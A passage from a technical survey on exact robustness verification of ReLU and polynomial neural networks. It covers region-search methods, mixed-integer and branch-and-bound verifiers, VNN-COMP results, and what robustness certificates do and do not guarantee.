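The part of the backward reachable set in each region is another polytope, and the union of these polytopes is the whole set. A decision region is also a backward reachable set, since it contains every input for which a particular label scores highest. An input is robust at radius ε if no other label's backward reachable set comes within ε of it.

Reachable sets are useful for systems that change over time. If a network predicts a system's next state from its current one, then T copies in a row form a single ReLU network that predicts the state T steps later. Vincent and Schwager trained a network of 12 neurons to predict how a damped pendulum moves in a tenth of a second. Fifty copies in a row, with 600 neurons, had 2,781 linear regions over starting angles within 90 degrees of the rest position and speeds of up to 90 degrees per second. RPM computed the forward reachable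 set in 87 seconds on a 2013 laptop. Every starting state led back into the starting range after 50 steps, although the result does not rule out that some states left the range in between.

The backward calculation revealed a fault in the model. Only positive starting angles led to a small neighbourhood of the rest position after 50 steps, whereas a real pendulum would behave symmetrically. A few simulated trajectories might not have shown this.

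RPM and polytope traversal were tested on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and five inputs, including the other aircraft's distance and heading. Under one safety property, a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Vincent and Schwager checked this property on four of the networks and compared RPM with three other exact methods. Of these, the face-lattice method computes reachable sets layer by layer, while Marabou and Reluplex split neurons into on and off cases.

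| Network | Result | RPM | Face lattice | Marabou | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,7 | Unsafe | 0.01 s | 6.66 s | 0.70 s | 2.15 s |
| 1,8 | Unsafe | 0.01 s | 5.45 s | 1.49 s | 4.32 s |
| 3,8 | Safe | 19.72 s | 9.35 s | 40.13 s | 231.28 s |
| 5,6 | Safe | 31.92 s | 17.28 s | 54.07 s | 366.39 s |

RPM can stop as soon as it finds an unsafe region, but the face-lattice method has to finish every layer before it gives a result. When the network was safe and RPM had to visit every region, it took about twice as long as the face-lattice method. The very short times for the unsafe networks are probably due more to easy cases than to efficient search, because Xu and colleagues found that every violation of this property was in the first region they visited. For a harder ACAS Xu property, their traversal needed up to about 10,000 regions to identify most of the violating networks.

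In a longer version of the RPM paper, Vincent and Schwager (2022) compute regions of attraction, which are sets of states from which a system settles at a stable resting point. RPM looks for resting points by solving Cx + d = x in each linear region and keeping the solutions that lie inside that region. A resting point is stable if every eigenvalue of C has magnitude less than 1. RPM then starts with a small polytope of states around the stable point that are known to settle there, and adds all the states that lead into it in one step, two steps and so on.

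RPM can do this much faster if the network is a homeomorphism, meaning that it is continuous and has a continuous inverse. The states leading into a connected set then also form a connected set, so RPM only needs to search outward from regions already known to contain such states. It checks for this property by comparing the signs of certain determinants across all the matrices C. Several of the trained networks passed the check, although their training did not require it.

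For a network that imitates a van der Pol oscillator, a standard example of nonlinear motion, the shortcut reduced the search over ten time steps from 33,946 regions to 2,735 and the running time from 16 minutes to one minute. Checking that the network was a homeomorphism required only the 248 regions of the one-step network, because applying a homeomorphism repeatedly gives another homeomorphism.

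The largest test was a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway using camera images. Vincent and Schwager replaced the camera with a network that predicts the image from the aircraft's position and heading, and joined it to the controller and a learned model of the motion. The combined network had only two inputs, although it processed images internally. It had 93,298 linear regions within 5 metres of the centre line and 15 degrees of the correct heading, and listing them took 44 hours. RPM found two stable resting points and computed regions of attraction for both over 51 steps. These results are exact for the combined network, but they apply to a real aircraft only as far as the learned camera and motion models are accurate.

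Later steps can take longer than listing the regions. In another test, a network that models a motorised pendulum had only 217 linear regions, but a separate toolbox then took ten hours to compute the states from which the motor can keep the pendulum within the allowed range.

### Causal explanations

*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* uses region search to explain why a controller chose an action. Its algorithm returns the non-redundant inequalities of the current region, together with those that put the chosen action's score above the others. These inequalities exactly describe a set of inputs that all lead to that action, though other inputs may lead to it too.

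To explain why the network did not choose some other action, the algorithm first looks in the current region for inputs that produce that action. If there are none, it tries every activation pattern that differs in one neuron, then every pattern that differs in two, and so on. It returns the inequalities that separate the original region from the first region found to contain such an input.

This order minimises the number of flipped neurons, not the size of the input change. In the running example, the algorithm would give 4 − x₂ > 0 as the reason the origin does not have label B, because label B occurs in the same region at x₂ > 4. The nearest input with label B, however, is across a wall, at (2.1, 0.7). In an aircraft controller with 300 neurons, there would be 4,455,100 patterns to check that differ in exactly three neurons.

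According to the paper, the search is exponential in the worst case but should usually end quickly. The paper reports no experiments on speed or on whether people find the explanations useful. Every inequality can involve every input, so these explanations suit controllers with a few meaningful inputs better than image classifiers.

### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier labels an input by majority vote among the k closest training examples. The label does not change gradually with the input, so gradient-based attacks need a smooth approximation of the classifier. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) points out that attacks on such an approximation do not reliably find the smallest change to the input that alters its label.

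The geometry is nevertheless simple. An input x is closer to example a than to example b when ‖x − a‖₂² ≤ ‖x − b‖₂². The term ‖x‖₂² appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

2(b − a)·x ≤ ‖b‖₂² − ‖a‖₂².

This is a linear inequality, so a hyperplane separates the inputs closer to a from those closer to b. With k = 1, the inputs closest to an example form a convex polytope called its Voronoi cell. For larger k, each cell contains the inputs with the same k nearest examples. The label is constant inside a cell, so each decision region is a union of cells.

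With k = 1, an exact method can compute the distance from the input to every cell with another label and keep the smallest. Larger values of k allow far more cells. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) gives an upper limit of "n choose k" cells for n examples, with k(n − k) inequalities per cell. For 1,000 examples, the limit is 1,000 cells with k = 1 and about 8 trillion with k = 5. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) describes an earlier method by Yang and colleagues that handled larger k by checking only a small set of nearby cells. Even then, the quadratic programs took too much computation for many real datasets because they had so many inequalities and dimensions.

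*Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2021) presents GeoAdEx, an algorithm that avoids listing the cells in advance. It starts in the input's cell and searches outward, nearest first, as GeoCert does. On the wall between two neighbouring cells, one of the k nearest examples is exactly as far away as an example outside the group. Crossing the wall swaps these two, much as crossing a boundary in a ReLU network flips a neuron. The predicted label changes only if the swap changes the majority. For example, if the nearest examples have labels A, A and B, replacing an A with a B changes the prediction, but replacing the B with another B does not.

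For example, let k = 1, with examples of label A at (0, 0) and (2, 0) and of label B at (3, 0) and (0, 6), and let the input be (0, 0). The input's cell has a wall at x₁ = 1, shared with the other A example, and a decision facet at x₂ = 3. After opening this cell, the search has bounded the robust radius between 1 and 3. It then crosses the wall at x₁ = 1 and finds a decision facet at x₁ = 2.5. No other facet in the queue is closer, so the radius is 2.5. The line halfway between (0, 0) and the nearest B example is 1.5 away, but inputs near (1.5, 0) are closest to the second A example and keep label A.

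If GeoAdEx finishes an exact search, the adversarial example it returns is provably the nearest one, by the same argument as for GeoCert. If the search stops early, the distance to the nearest unopened cell is a certified lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and the closest adversarial example found so far gives an upper bound. The gradient-based attack in the 2020 paper on minimum-norm examples provides an initial upper bound, and the search can ignore any cell farther away than that.

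For larger k, Sitawarin and colleagues use approximations to keep the search manageable. A search that might leave out a cell or overestimate a distance cannot provide a certificate, but the distance to any input it finds with another label is still an upper bound on the smallest adversarial change. Their approximate search found smaller adversarial changes than earlier attacks on a variety of datasets. The earlier attacks had therefore overestimated robustness, and the new results may still overestimate it by an unknown amount.

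### Curved boundaries and the Euclidean distance degree

A polynomial network replaces ReLU with a power such as t² or t³, so its scores are polynomials and one formula holds over the whole input space. The search has no region boundaries to cross, but the decision boundary is curved. Lines from the input can meet a curved surface at right angles at many points, whereas a plane has only one such point. The nearest label change is at one of these points.

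Alexandr and colleagues study how many such candidates there are. If g is the margin between two labels and q is the input, a candidate x satisfies

g(x) = 0 and x − q = λ∇g(x) for some number λ.

The first equation means that x is on the boundary, and the second means that the line from q to x is perpendicular to the boundary at x. The Euclidean distance degree (ED degree) is the number of solutions for a typical q. It includes solutions with complex coordinates, which are not real inputs, because the count is then the same for almost every q.

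An ellipse has ED degree 4. If a network with two hidden neurons has margin g = 1 − x₁²/4 − x₂², one label covers the inside of an ellipse 4 units wide and 2 units high. For q = (0.5, 0), the second equation holds when x₂ = 0 or x₁ = 2/3. Combining each case with g = 0 gives the four candidates.

| Candidate | Distance from (0.5, 0) |
|---|---|
| (2/3, 0.943) | 0.957 |
| (2/3, −0.943) | 0.957 |
| (2, 0) | 1.5 |
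| (−2, 0) | 2.5 |

The robust radius is therefore 0.957. At q, the margin falls fastest directly to the right, so an attack that follows the slope reaches the boundary at (2, 0), which is 57% farther from q than the nearest label change.

If q moves outside the ellipse to (3, 0), only (2, 0) and (−2, 0) remain real. The other two solutions become the complex points (4, ±√3·i). Special shapes can have fewer candidates. A parabola has ED degree 3, and a circle has ED degree 2 because its only candidates are the nearest and farthest points.

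For a network with n inputs, one hidden layer of h neurons and the activation tᵈ, Alexandr and colleagues prove that the ED degree for typical weights is

d·(1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)^(m−1)), where m is the smaller of n and h.

With square activations, the number of candidates (the ED degree) is only 2m. With cubes, it is 3(2ᵐ − 1), which is 21 for m = 3 and 765 for m = 8. A cubic network with 784 inputs and an equally wide hidden layer would have about 3 × 10²³⁶ candidates. Narrow layers reduce the number. In one network with three inputs, square activations and hidden layers of three and two neurons, the ED degree was 36, compared with 52 when both layers have at least three neurons.

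Within a linear region of a ReLU network, the boundary between two labels lies on one hyperplane, which has ED degree 1. Each region is therefore easy to handle, and the difficulty comes from the number of regions. A polynomial network has only one piece, but there may be an enormous number of candidates for the nearest boundary point.

Alexandr and colleagues find the candidates using homotopy continuation. They begin with a simpler set of equations whose solutions they know, gradually change it into the equations for the network, and follow each solution as the equations change. They repeat this for every rival label, discard the non-real solutions at the end, and keep the smallest distance. They certify the input if that distance is greater than ε.

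Only the real solutions matter, but this method has to follow the complex ones too because it cannot identify the real ones in advance. For random networks with a very wide hidden layer, the paper proves that the average number of real solutions grows no faster than d^(n/2) as the power d increases, which is roughly the square root of the total. With one input and d = 3, the average is 3/√5, or about 1.3.

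The certificate also depends on finding every solution. If the calculation loses the nearest candidate, the reported radius can be too large. Alexandr and colleagues lost solutions when counting candidates for a simplified form of attention, a component of many language models, and had to change their method for that count. The equations also miss a sharp cusp in the boundary, even if it is the nearest point, because the margin has zero slope there.

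Their robustness benchmark uses networks with eight inputs, two labels, and one hidden layer of 6 or 10 neurons, with squares or cubes as activations. By the formula above, the ED degree for squares is 12 with 6 neurons and 16 with 10, and for cubes it is 189 with 6 neurons and 765 with 10. The 160 test cases use ℓ2 radii of 0.2 and 0.5. Half have a known adversarial example within the radius, so any verifier that certifies one of these is unsound. The other half have no planted example but still may not be robust.

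The attention models, which had up to ten input variables, had fewer candidates than their size would suggest. With ten variables, the largest ED degree was 1,155, compared with 3,069 for a typical cubic boundary. Alexandr and colleagues also propose training networks to have simpler boundaries, much as the maximum margin regulariser trains ReLU networks to have larger linear regions. In a two-input example, a small penalty pushed the boundary towards a pair of crossing lines, which reduced the ED degree from 4 to 2.

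## How region search scales with network size

The running time of a region search depends on how many linear regions meet the ball around the input and how long the search spends on each one. The time per region grows fairly slowly with network size, but the number of regions can grow much faster. With N hidden neurons and d inputs, each region has N inequalities with d coefficients each, or N·d coefficients in all. For VGG-16, a photograph classifier with about 13.6 million ReLUs and 150,528 inputs, storing one region's coefficients would take about 8 terabytes, although a method can avoid storing them, as the scaled-up attack of Croce and colleagues does.

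### How many regions a network can have

A single hidden layer of n neurons cuts the d-dimensional input space along n hyperplanes. The largest possible number of regions is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n hyperplanes. Three lines in a plane give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. The first line makes two regions and the second makes four. The third crosses both earlier lines, which divide it into three pieces, and each piece cuts one region in two. Gaines and Bi counted the regions of one-layer networks with eight neurons and four inputs and found 163 every time, which is 1 + 8 + 28 + 56 + 70.

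If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum equals 2ⁿ. A first layer of only 20 neurons can therefore divide the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images into 1,048,576 regions.

Each later layer can cut every existing region again, so the limits for the separate layers multiply. In some networks, the number of regions does grow this way. For example, the function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Passing the output through another copy of the function doubles the number of linear pieces on this interval. Ten copies in a row use 20 neurons and have 1,024 pieces there, whereas 20 neurons in one layer can make at most 21 pieces on the whole line.

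### How many regions trained networks have

Ordinary networks have far fewer regions than this worst case allows. Hanin and Rolnick proved in 2019 that for randomly initialised networks with N neurons in total and a fixed number d of inputs, the expected number of regions grows no faster than Nᵈ, whatever the depth. The number of regions for a single layer of N neurons grows at the same rate.

Gaines and Bi's region counts fit this result well. They trained small networks with five inputs and hidden layers of 16 neurons, then listed all the regions. The last two columns of the table come from the formula above.

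| Hidden layers | Regions found (average) | Limit from multiplying the layers | One layer with the same total of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,885 | 6,885 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 269,000 | 47 million | 243,000 |
| 3 | 1.78 million | 330 billion | 1.93 million |
| 4 | 5.03 million | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 8.30 million |

Depth added almost no regions beyond what the extra neurons would have given in one layer. But even Nᵈ is very large for a moderate number of inputs. Gaines and Bi stopped their search after 8 million regions for two networks of 128 neurons, one with eight inputs and one with ten. A single layer of 128 neurons over ten inputs can have about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ regions. Hyperlyve, the parallel program described earlier, would take more than a thousand years to list them all at the speed at which it listed 6.4 million. For images, where d is in the hundreds or thousands, Nᵈ is too large to limit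 the search in practice.

A network can have many regions, but they are not many steps apart. Gaines and Bi estimated that in their largest five-input networks, a path between any two regions needs to cross at most about 71 walls. They also proved that in a network with ℓ layers of at most m neurons each, this maximum grows no faster than m^ℓ, regardless of the number of inputs. Searches are therefore difficult because of the number of routes rather than their length.

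Counting a network's regions in advance, to predict how long a search would take, is intractable in general. Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the number of regions to within an exponential factor.

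### Regions inside the ball

A verifier has to check only the regions within ε of the input. If u neurons are unstable within that distance, there are at most 2ᵘ activation patterns to check. The actual number may be lower. In the running example, two neurons are unstable within 2.5 of the origin, but their walls are parallel, so they form three regions instead of four.

The number of regions also depends on the number of inputs. Thirty unstable neurons in the first layer make at most 466 regions if the network has two inputs, but can make more than a billion if it has 30 or more. This helps explain why region search could fully examine learned controllers with a few inputs, while FGP ran out of time on some MNIST networks with 120 neurons.

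Regions may also be unevenly distributed. In both classification tasks that Gaines and Bi studied, regions containing training data were more often unbounded than other regions. They suggest that the networks may concentrate their complexity between the classes, where the decision boundary lies. If so, a search would meet more regions as it approached the boundary.

### What the hardness results say

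Deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given ℓ∞ distance is NP-complete. It is at least as hard as every other problem in NP because ReLU networks can encode logical formulas.

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, turns 3-SAT formulas into networks with one hidden layer to create test problems with known answers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them.

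A simplified version with a single margin shows the idea. Let each variable be an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).

1. For the clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", add the neuron ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂). For true/false inputs, it equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if the clause holds.
2. For each variable, add ReLU(xᵢ) − 2·ReLU(xᵢ − ½). This is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so it penalises values that are neither true nor false.
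3. Let the margin be the sum of all these terms.

The allowed inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around (½, …, ½). The margin is never negative in this ball, and it reaches zero exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast verifier that always gave the right answer would also solve 3-SAT quickly. With 100 variables, the largest number in the competition's problems, the ball has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, each in a different linear region.

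Weng and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the ℓ1 distance within a factor of roughly ln N for a network with N neurons. With 1,000 neurons, ln N is about 6.9.

Both results concern the worst case over all networks, so they don't show how long a search will take on a particular trained network. An algorithm could still be fast and accurate on most of the networks people use. The results apply to every exact method, so they give no reason to prefer one exact method over another. They also don't rule out efficient search when the number of inputs is small. With a fixed number of inputs and layers, the number of regions grows only polynomially with the width of the layers, and so does the time to search them all.

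### Encoding one ReLU for a mixed-integer solver

MIP describes all the regions at once instead of visiting them. Suppose a neuron has the value x before ReLU and y after it, and that x lies between l and u for every input in the ball. If the neuron is unstable, so that l < 0 < u, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* introduces a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with four inequalities:

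y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, and y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

When a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ x. Together with y ≥ x, this gives y = x, and y ≥ 0 then requires x ≥ 0. When a = 0, we get y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 gives y = 0, and y ≥ x then requires x ≤ 0. The four inequalities therefore describe ReLU exactly.

Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 gives a relaxation. The two upper limits on y then combine into y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line that CROWN uses. The solver can optimise over this larger set quickly. It needs to try a = 0 and a = 1 separately only when the relaxation is too loose to give an answer.

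Narrow limits l and u are essential. The MIP verifier first computes them by interval arithmetic, and solves a linear program for a neuron only if interval arithmetic leaves its state undecided. On a convolutional MNIST network trained for provable robustness, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, verification took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. The solver examined fewer than two subproblems on average, and the median was zero. When the verifier computed the limits over all valid images instead of only those in the ball, the averages rose to 58 seconds and 650 subproblems. The same paper was the first to determine exactly what percentage of MNIST test images have an adversarial example within 0.1 for a given network. It found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the images and proved the network robust on all the others.

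### Branch and bound with linear bounds

General-purpose solvers solve their subproblems mostly on CPUs. α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier in recent competitions, replaces most of that work with bounds that a GPU can compute for many subproblems at once. It builds on CROWN's affine lower bound on the margin.

1. Compute limits for every neuron and an affine lower bound on the margin.
2. Improve the bound by adjusting the lower lines. For an unstable neuron with value z, the line αz lies below ReLU(z) for any α between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent looks for the values of α that give the highest bound.
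3. If the bound is positive throughout the ball, this subproblem contains no label change. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
4. Compute new bounds for both subproblems. Each one now has an exact formula for the chosen neuron, along with the condition z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0.
5. Repeat until every subproblem has a positive bound, which proves robustness, or until the search finds an adversarial example.

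The β in the name is a multiplier that includes the condition from step 4 in the bound. In the subproblem with z ≥ 0, βz is never negative for β ≥ 0. This means g − βz is at most g, so any lower bound on g − βz is also a lower bound on the margin g. Gradient ascent chooses β along with α, and the verifier does not have to solve a linear program.

The current version also adds cutting planes, extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation, and uses a MIP solver for some smaller networks. Another component, *Clip-and-Verify*, uses linear constraints to remove parts of the input space that cannot contain a label change. The verifier's developers report in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that Clip-and-Verify can reduce both problem size and running time by more than half when checking the stability of learned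 controllers.

### One bound for many regions

In the running example, the ball of radius 1.9 around the origin meets three linear regions, so a search ordered by distance has to open all three. A single CROWN bound is enough for the whole ball:

g ≥ 2.65 − 0.711x₁ − x₂.

Its lowest value in the ball is 0.32, so the label cannot change there.

At radius 2.1, the corresponding bound falls to −0.32, which is inconclusive. Branch and bound then splits on the second neuron, which switches at x₁ = 1. With the neuron on, g ≥ 7 − 3x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.36 in the ball. With it off, g ≥ 4 − x₂, which is at least 1.9. The off-case bound covers both the left and middle regions, so the verifier doesn't have to separate them.

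The saving here is one region, but it can be much larger. Consider a network with 20 inputs and the margin

g = 1 − 0.01·(ReLU(x₁ − 0.1) + … + ReLU(x₂₀ − 0.1)).

Every combination of on and off neurons occurs within ℓ∞ distance 1 of the origin, which makes 1,048,576 regions. All of them come within 0.1 of the origin, so GeoCert ordered by distance would have to examine every one to prove robustness at radius 1. But each ReLU is at most 0.9 in this ball, so the margin is at least 1 − 20 × 0.009 = 0.82, which proves robustness without searching any regions.

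GeoCert's Lipschitz potential would also solve this case immediately. It too bounds the margin over many regions, so it gives a lower bound of 5 before the search crosses any wall. The best additions to region search, including LayerCert's interval check and its CROWN half-space, take this use of bounds over many regions from the rival approach.

When its bounds stay loose, branch and bound may in the worst case keep splitting until it has fixed every unstable neuron, so that each subproblem is a single activation pattern. It may even examine patterns that no input produces. Relusplitter, a tool that supplied one of the competition's benchmarks, makes verification harder by rewriting a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. It can do this with the identity t = c + ReLU(t − c) − ReLU(c − t), which adds a boundary between activation regions at t = c without changing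 any output. The rewritten network would also be harder for a region search, since both methods depend on how a network represents its function as well as on the function itself.

### What region search offers in return

A search ordered by distance gives a lower bound that rises as it runs and, when it finishes, the nearest point where the label changes. Branch and bound at a fixed ε proves nothing about that radius if it stops early, and any adversarial example it finds may be far from the nearest one. Distance-ordered search has a smaller advantage over a MIP solver that minimises the distance directly.

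Region search also works with any ℓp distance for which finding the nearest point of a polytope is a convex problem. The MIP encoding can handle ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ without extra binary variables, and CROWN's bounds are not limited to ℓ∞ either, so the choice of distance does not clearly favour region search. VNN-COMP defines robustness problems as boxes, with a lower and upper limit for each input, which suits ℓ∞ distance, so its rankings provide little evidence about ℓ2, the distance for which FGP had its largest lead over MIP.

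### The verification competition

VNN-COMP runs all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. The best tool on each benchmark always gets the maximum of 100 points. The main track had 16 benchmarks in 2025, for a maximum total of 1,600 points, and 24 in 2026, for a maximum of 2,400.

| Tool | 2025 place and score | 2026 place and score |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1st; 1,566.9 | 1st; 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | Not entered | 2nd; 2,278.6 |
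| PyRAT | 3rd; 1,228.4 | 3rd; 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 2nd; 1,430.2 | 4th; 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 5th; 796.4 | 5th; 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 4th; 987.2 | 6th; 1,055.5 |
| n2v | Not entered | 8th; 984.5 |
| nnenum | 6th; 740.3 | 11th; 489.3 |

The leading tools combine bounds on sets of outputs with branch and bound. Vibecheck is unusual mainly because two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

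GeoCert, LayerCert and FGP did not take part in either year. The most similar entrants were nnenum, NNV and n2v, which push a set of inputs through the network one layer at a time. In exact mode, such a tool splits the set whenever a neuron would be on for some of the inputs and off for others, so the final pieces correspond to linear regions. These tools also use faster approximations, and NNV turns to exact analysis only when those fail. Their rankings are therefore weak evidence of how a pure region search would perform. No pure region search was entered, which suggests that its developers no longer consider it competitive on these benchmarks.

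The networks range from small controllers to VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. The ACAS Xu aircraft networks have about 13,000 parameters, and the classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two sets of small photographs, have 2.5 to 3.8 million. A larger network is not necessarily harder to verify. Some VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, so most neurons may be stable. The scores are also relative, so a tool can get 100 points on a benchmark where every tool fails on most problems.

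α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the 2026 main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. SuperSimple, which uses only a gradient-based attack and CROWN bounds without splitting, solved 1,551, 544 of them by proof. Splitting probably accounts for much of the difference, though SuperSimple also ran without a GPU and had results on fewer benchmarks.

Exact verification of image classifiers remains difficult even for the winner, α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark of six convolutional networks, all trained to be easy to certify. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network, and 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts timed out. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, timeouts rose from 6.6% to 14.3% when the network was wider. At 8/255, the rate was 1.3% for both widths. An exact method can therefore handle most images on these networks,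 which the hardness results alone would not have suggested, but a larger network can still add considerably to the computing time.

### Refining regions only where necessary

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches in *Just-in-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-Type Networks*. Their method starts with the whole search area as one polytope and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the margin for every polytope it creates. It repeatedly takes the polytope with the widest gap between its bounds. If the lower bound shows that the label cannot change there, the polytope becomes part of the certificate. If the upper bound is negative, the method returns a counterexample. Otherwise, it splits only that polytope by adding one hyperplane, such as the switching surface of a neuron.

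The bounds are valid whenever the search stops, and they become exact once a polytope lies within one linear region. Like branch and bound, the method can also certify a large polytope without listing the regions inside it. Duan and colleagues tested a minimal prototype on small networks, so its speed on competition-size networks is unknown.

GPUs help most where the work on each region or subproblem consists of ordinary network operations. This is why FGP can process regions in batches, and Vibecheck uses a GPU for its branch and bound. But faster processing does not change how quickly the number of regions grows with network size. If each unstable neuron doubles the number of regions, a thousandfold speedup makes up for about ten more unstable neurons.

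### Which architectures have linear regions

A network has linear regions if every operation in it is affine or piecewise linear. Fully connected layers, convolutions, average pooling and skip connections are affine. Batch normalisation is also affine after training, because it then rescales by fixed constants. ReLU, leaky ReLU and the absolute value each have two linear pieces. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, is piecewise linear too, but the activation pattern has to include which value was largest. Walls also occur where two of these values are equal.

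Standard transformers, the networks behind current language models, do not have linear regions. Their attention layers use softmax to turn scores sᵢ into weights e^(sᵢ)/Σe^(sⱼ), then multiply these weights by values that also depend on the input. Many transformers also use the activation GELU, which multiplies t by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t. Its slope changes continuously, so it is not affine on any interval. A search that moves from one affine piece to the next therefore has no pieces to enumerate. Replacing the curves with many short straight pieces would create regions, but a certificate would then apply only to the approximation unless it also accounted for the error.

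Bound propagation is less restricted, since it can enclose a curve between two lines much as it encloses ReLU. α,β-CROWN supports transformers, but the ones it can verify are small. The competition's transformer benchmark uses two image classifiers with two or three layers, three attention heads and about 70,000 parameters. Its designers, who also develop α,β-CROWN, kept the networks shallow and narrow and replaced the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation. The networks correctly classify about 60% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images.

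The competition includes a language benchmark, safeNLP, that avoids verifying the language model itself. As Kaulen and colleagues describe, the language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list, for example to detect a user asking whether they are talking to a machine. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box containing the lists for all the rewordings. The verifier has to prove that every point in the box gets the right label. The classifier has few enough neurons and inputs that a region search would be reasonable to try. The proof would cover only the classifier, and a new rewording could still fall outside the box.

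## What a robustness certificate guarantees and what it leaves out

A robustness certificate proves that a given network assigns the same label to an input q and to every valid input within a radius ε of q. Changing the network, the input q, the distance measure, the radius or the set of valid inputs gives a different statement, which may be false.

In the running example, the statement holds at the origin for every ℓ2 radius below 2.214 and every ℓ∞ radius below 1.75. If only inputs with x₁ ≤ 1 are valid, the label change at (2.1, 0.7) no longer counts and the ℓ2 limit rises to 4, but that certificate does not apply if inputs can reach x₁ = 2. The certificate covers only the network's exact weights, so a retrained or compressed copy needs a new one.

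A certificate can also be true but uninformative if its radius is too small. Most image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, so an ℓ∞ ball around q with a radius below 1/255 contains no other stored image.

### Stable but wrong labels

A robustness certificate applies to the label the network predicts, which may be wrong. For example, a network that labels every image "cat" has an infinite robust radius at every input, even though it mislabels every image that isn't of a cat.

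Real networks show a milder version of this. Fromherz and colleagues ran FGP on 100 CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, using a convolutional network trained for easy verification. FGP certified 86 of the images, but the network labelled only 27 of those correctly. The other 59 certificates prove that a wrong label is stable. Verified robust accuracy therefore counts only images that are both correctly labelled and certified.

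Papers differ on whether a misclassified input can count as robust. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* calls an input robust only if the network predicts the true label throughout the ball, so a misclassified image is never robust. Two papers can therefore report different percentages of robust inputs for the same network and images.

### Balls that are too small and too large

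The example image is black, 28 by 28 pixels, with one white vertical stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 tall. A person would read it as a 1. The table gives the size of four changes to it.

| Change | Pixels affected | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size | Still a 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim the stroke by 10% | 40, by 0.1 each | 0.63 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Add a bar of 2 by 5 pixels at the top, making a 7 | 10, by 1 each | 3.16 | 1 | No |
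| Move the stroke one pixel to the right | 40, by 1 each | 6.32 | 1 | Yes |
| Erase the stroke | 40, by 1 each | 6.32 | 1 | No |

Moving the stroke turns 20 pixels from white to black and 20 from black to white, so the ℓ2 norm of the change is √40 ≈ 6.32. A person would hardly notice the move, but this norm is about 25 times the radius of 0.25 used in FGP's main experiment.

A larger radius does not solve this, because any ℓ2 ball around the original image that contains the image with the moved stroke also contains the 7 and the blank image. A good classifier should change its label inside that ball, so a certificate at that radius would prove that the network misclassifies some of the images in it.

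If any classifier gives two images different labels, the balls around them in which those labels stay constant cannot overlap, so the two robust radii add up to at most the distance between the images. A network that classifies both the 1 and the 7 correctly must therefore have an ℓ2 radius of 1.58 or less at one of them. In ℓ∞ distance, a grey image with every pixel at 0.5 lies within 0.5 of every valid image, so no network can be robust at that radius on two images with different labels.

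The changes a certificate covers also depend on the distance measure. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains the dimmed stroke, but an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.25 does not. For an image with d pixels, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r implies an ℓ∞ certificate of radius only r/√d, so with 784 pixels, 0.25 becomes about 0.009. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius 0.1 implies an ℓ2 certificate of radius only 0.1, although the corners of its ball are 2.8 from the center in ℓ2 distance. Because these conversions lose most of the guarantee, it is better to certify directly in the distance that matters.

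### The other meaning of "geometric robustness"

Some papers, such as *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović et al., 2019), use "geometric robustness" for a different property, that the label stays the same when the image is rotated, shifted or similarly transformed. In GeoCert, "geometric" refers to the method of proof.

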